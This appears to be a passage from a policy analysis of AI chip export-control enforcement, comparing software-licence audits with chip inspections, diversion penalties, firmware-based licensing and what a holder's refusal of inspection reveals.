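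No state requested a challenge inspection during the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though states accused each other of violations. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing or provoke retaliation. A right to inspect chips might go unused for the same reasons, so routine visits would be safer than relying on states to request inspections.

Random return requests would let BIS check chips without entering the holder's building or seeing its racks. Avellar suggests that BIS could name particular chips and give the holder 24–48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar rates the method highly, whereas CSET judged mail-in inspections not secure enough. The difference may stem partly from the deadline and from how carefully embassy staff check the chip, since a substitute with a copied label could pass a quick check of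 the serial number.

### Whether a later payment can repair the harm

Buying the missing licences usually gives a software vendor most of what it wanted. The Navy's payment to Bitmanagement did not undo the copying, but it made up for lost revenue, which a court could estimate. Fining the original holder of a diverted accelerator, however, does not stop the new holder from using it.

In November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte was investigating reports that a rack it had built, a GB300 NVL72 holding 72 of Nvidia's advanced chips, was in a Shanghai data centre (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026). If the reports are right, neither Gigabyte nor BIS can simply send someone to collect it. The Justice Department can investigate and prosecute, as it is doing with Megaspeed, but a conviction would not bring back any chips that had reached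 China.

Delay makes the harm worse. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 1,000 diverted H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, the period within which IAPS hopes to detect diversion. That exceeds the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act imposes extra safety duties. An auditor could therefore meet the six-month target and still detect the diversion only after the training run had finished.

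Penalties can still deter smugglers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments for anyone found with unauthorised chips. If a smuggler gains $10,000 on each chip and authorities catch one in four, Epoch AI's central assumption for smuggling into China, a fine would have to exceed $40,000 per detected chip to remove the expected profit. If auditors caught 95%, about $10,500 would be enough. But a shell company with no money could not pay either fine, so prison or the loss of future supplies is probably a stronger deterrent.

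The premise is more plausible for domestic oversight. If a cloud company forgot to register 500 chips, it could register them the next day, and a regulator could check what the chips had been used for. Registering them late would repair most of the harm unless someone had used them for prohibited training in the meantime.

Chip designers could also make accelerators more like licensed software. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes firmware that requires a licence from a regulator. The holder of chips on an isolated network could collect their device identifiers and send them to the regulator, which would issue licences if it approved. If the licences expired, the regulator could refuse to renew them for diverted chips.

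This would make a discrepancy partly reversible, but it would also make disclosure much more alarming. A foreign buyer who dislikes reporting a chip's location will like it even less if the US government can let the chip's licence lapse. The firmware would also have to withstand tampering by people with physical control of the chip, and it would not affect older chips unless their holders installed an update.

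### Cooperative and determined holders

The comparison is strongest when a chip holder expects to need more chips, has agreed to inspections before delivery, and would lose more from being caught cheating than it could gain. A large American cloud company with data centres in Malaysia might meet all of these conditions. It could declare its inventory, let an auditor choose a sample, and have a fortnight to explain any discrepancies. Most discrepancies would probably result from late paperwork or repairs, and the company could correct them without anyone losing control of a chip.

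For this company, the regulator could safely adopt much of the software model, including advance notice of some visits, confidentiality and modest penalties for mistakes. A holder determined to deceive the regulator could exploit the same concessions. Given notice, it could borrow chips from another site, and it could cite confidentiality to keep an auditor out of a hall. If it could choose the auditor, it would pick a lax one, and it could treat a modest fine as a cost of smuggling. A determined state could refuse entry altogether.

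A regulator will not know at first whether a holder is honest or concealing chips, but it can learn something from how the holder responds to an inspection. Suppose that 2% of holders are concealing chips, and that 90% of those refuse or obstruct an inspection. If 5% of honest holders also refuse because they fear for their secrets, only about 27% of refusals will come from concealers. If sealed declarations and managed access reduce honest refusals to 1%, that share rises to about 65%. Protecting honest holders' secrets would therefore also make a refusal much stronger evidence of concealment.
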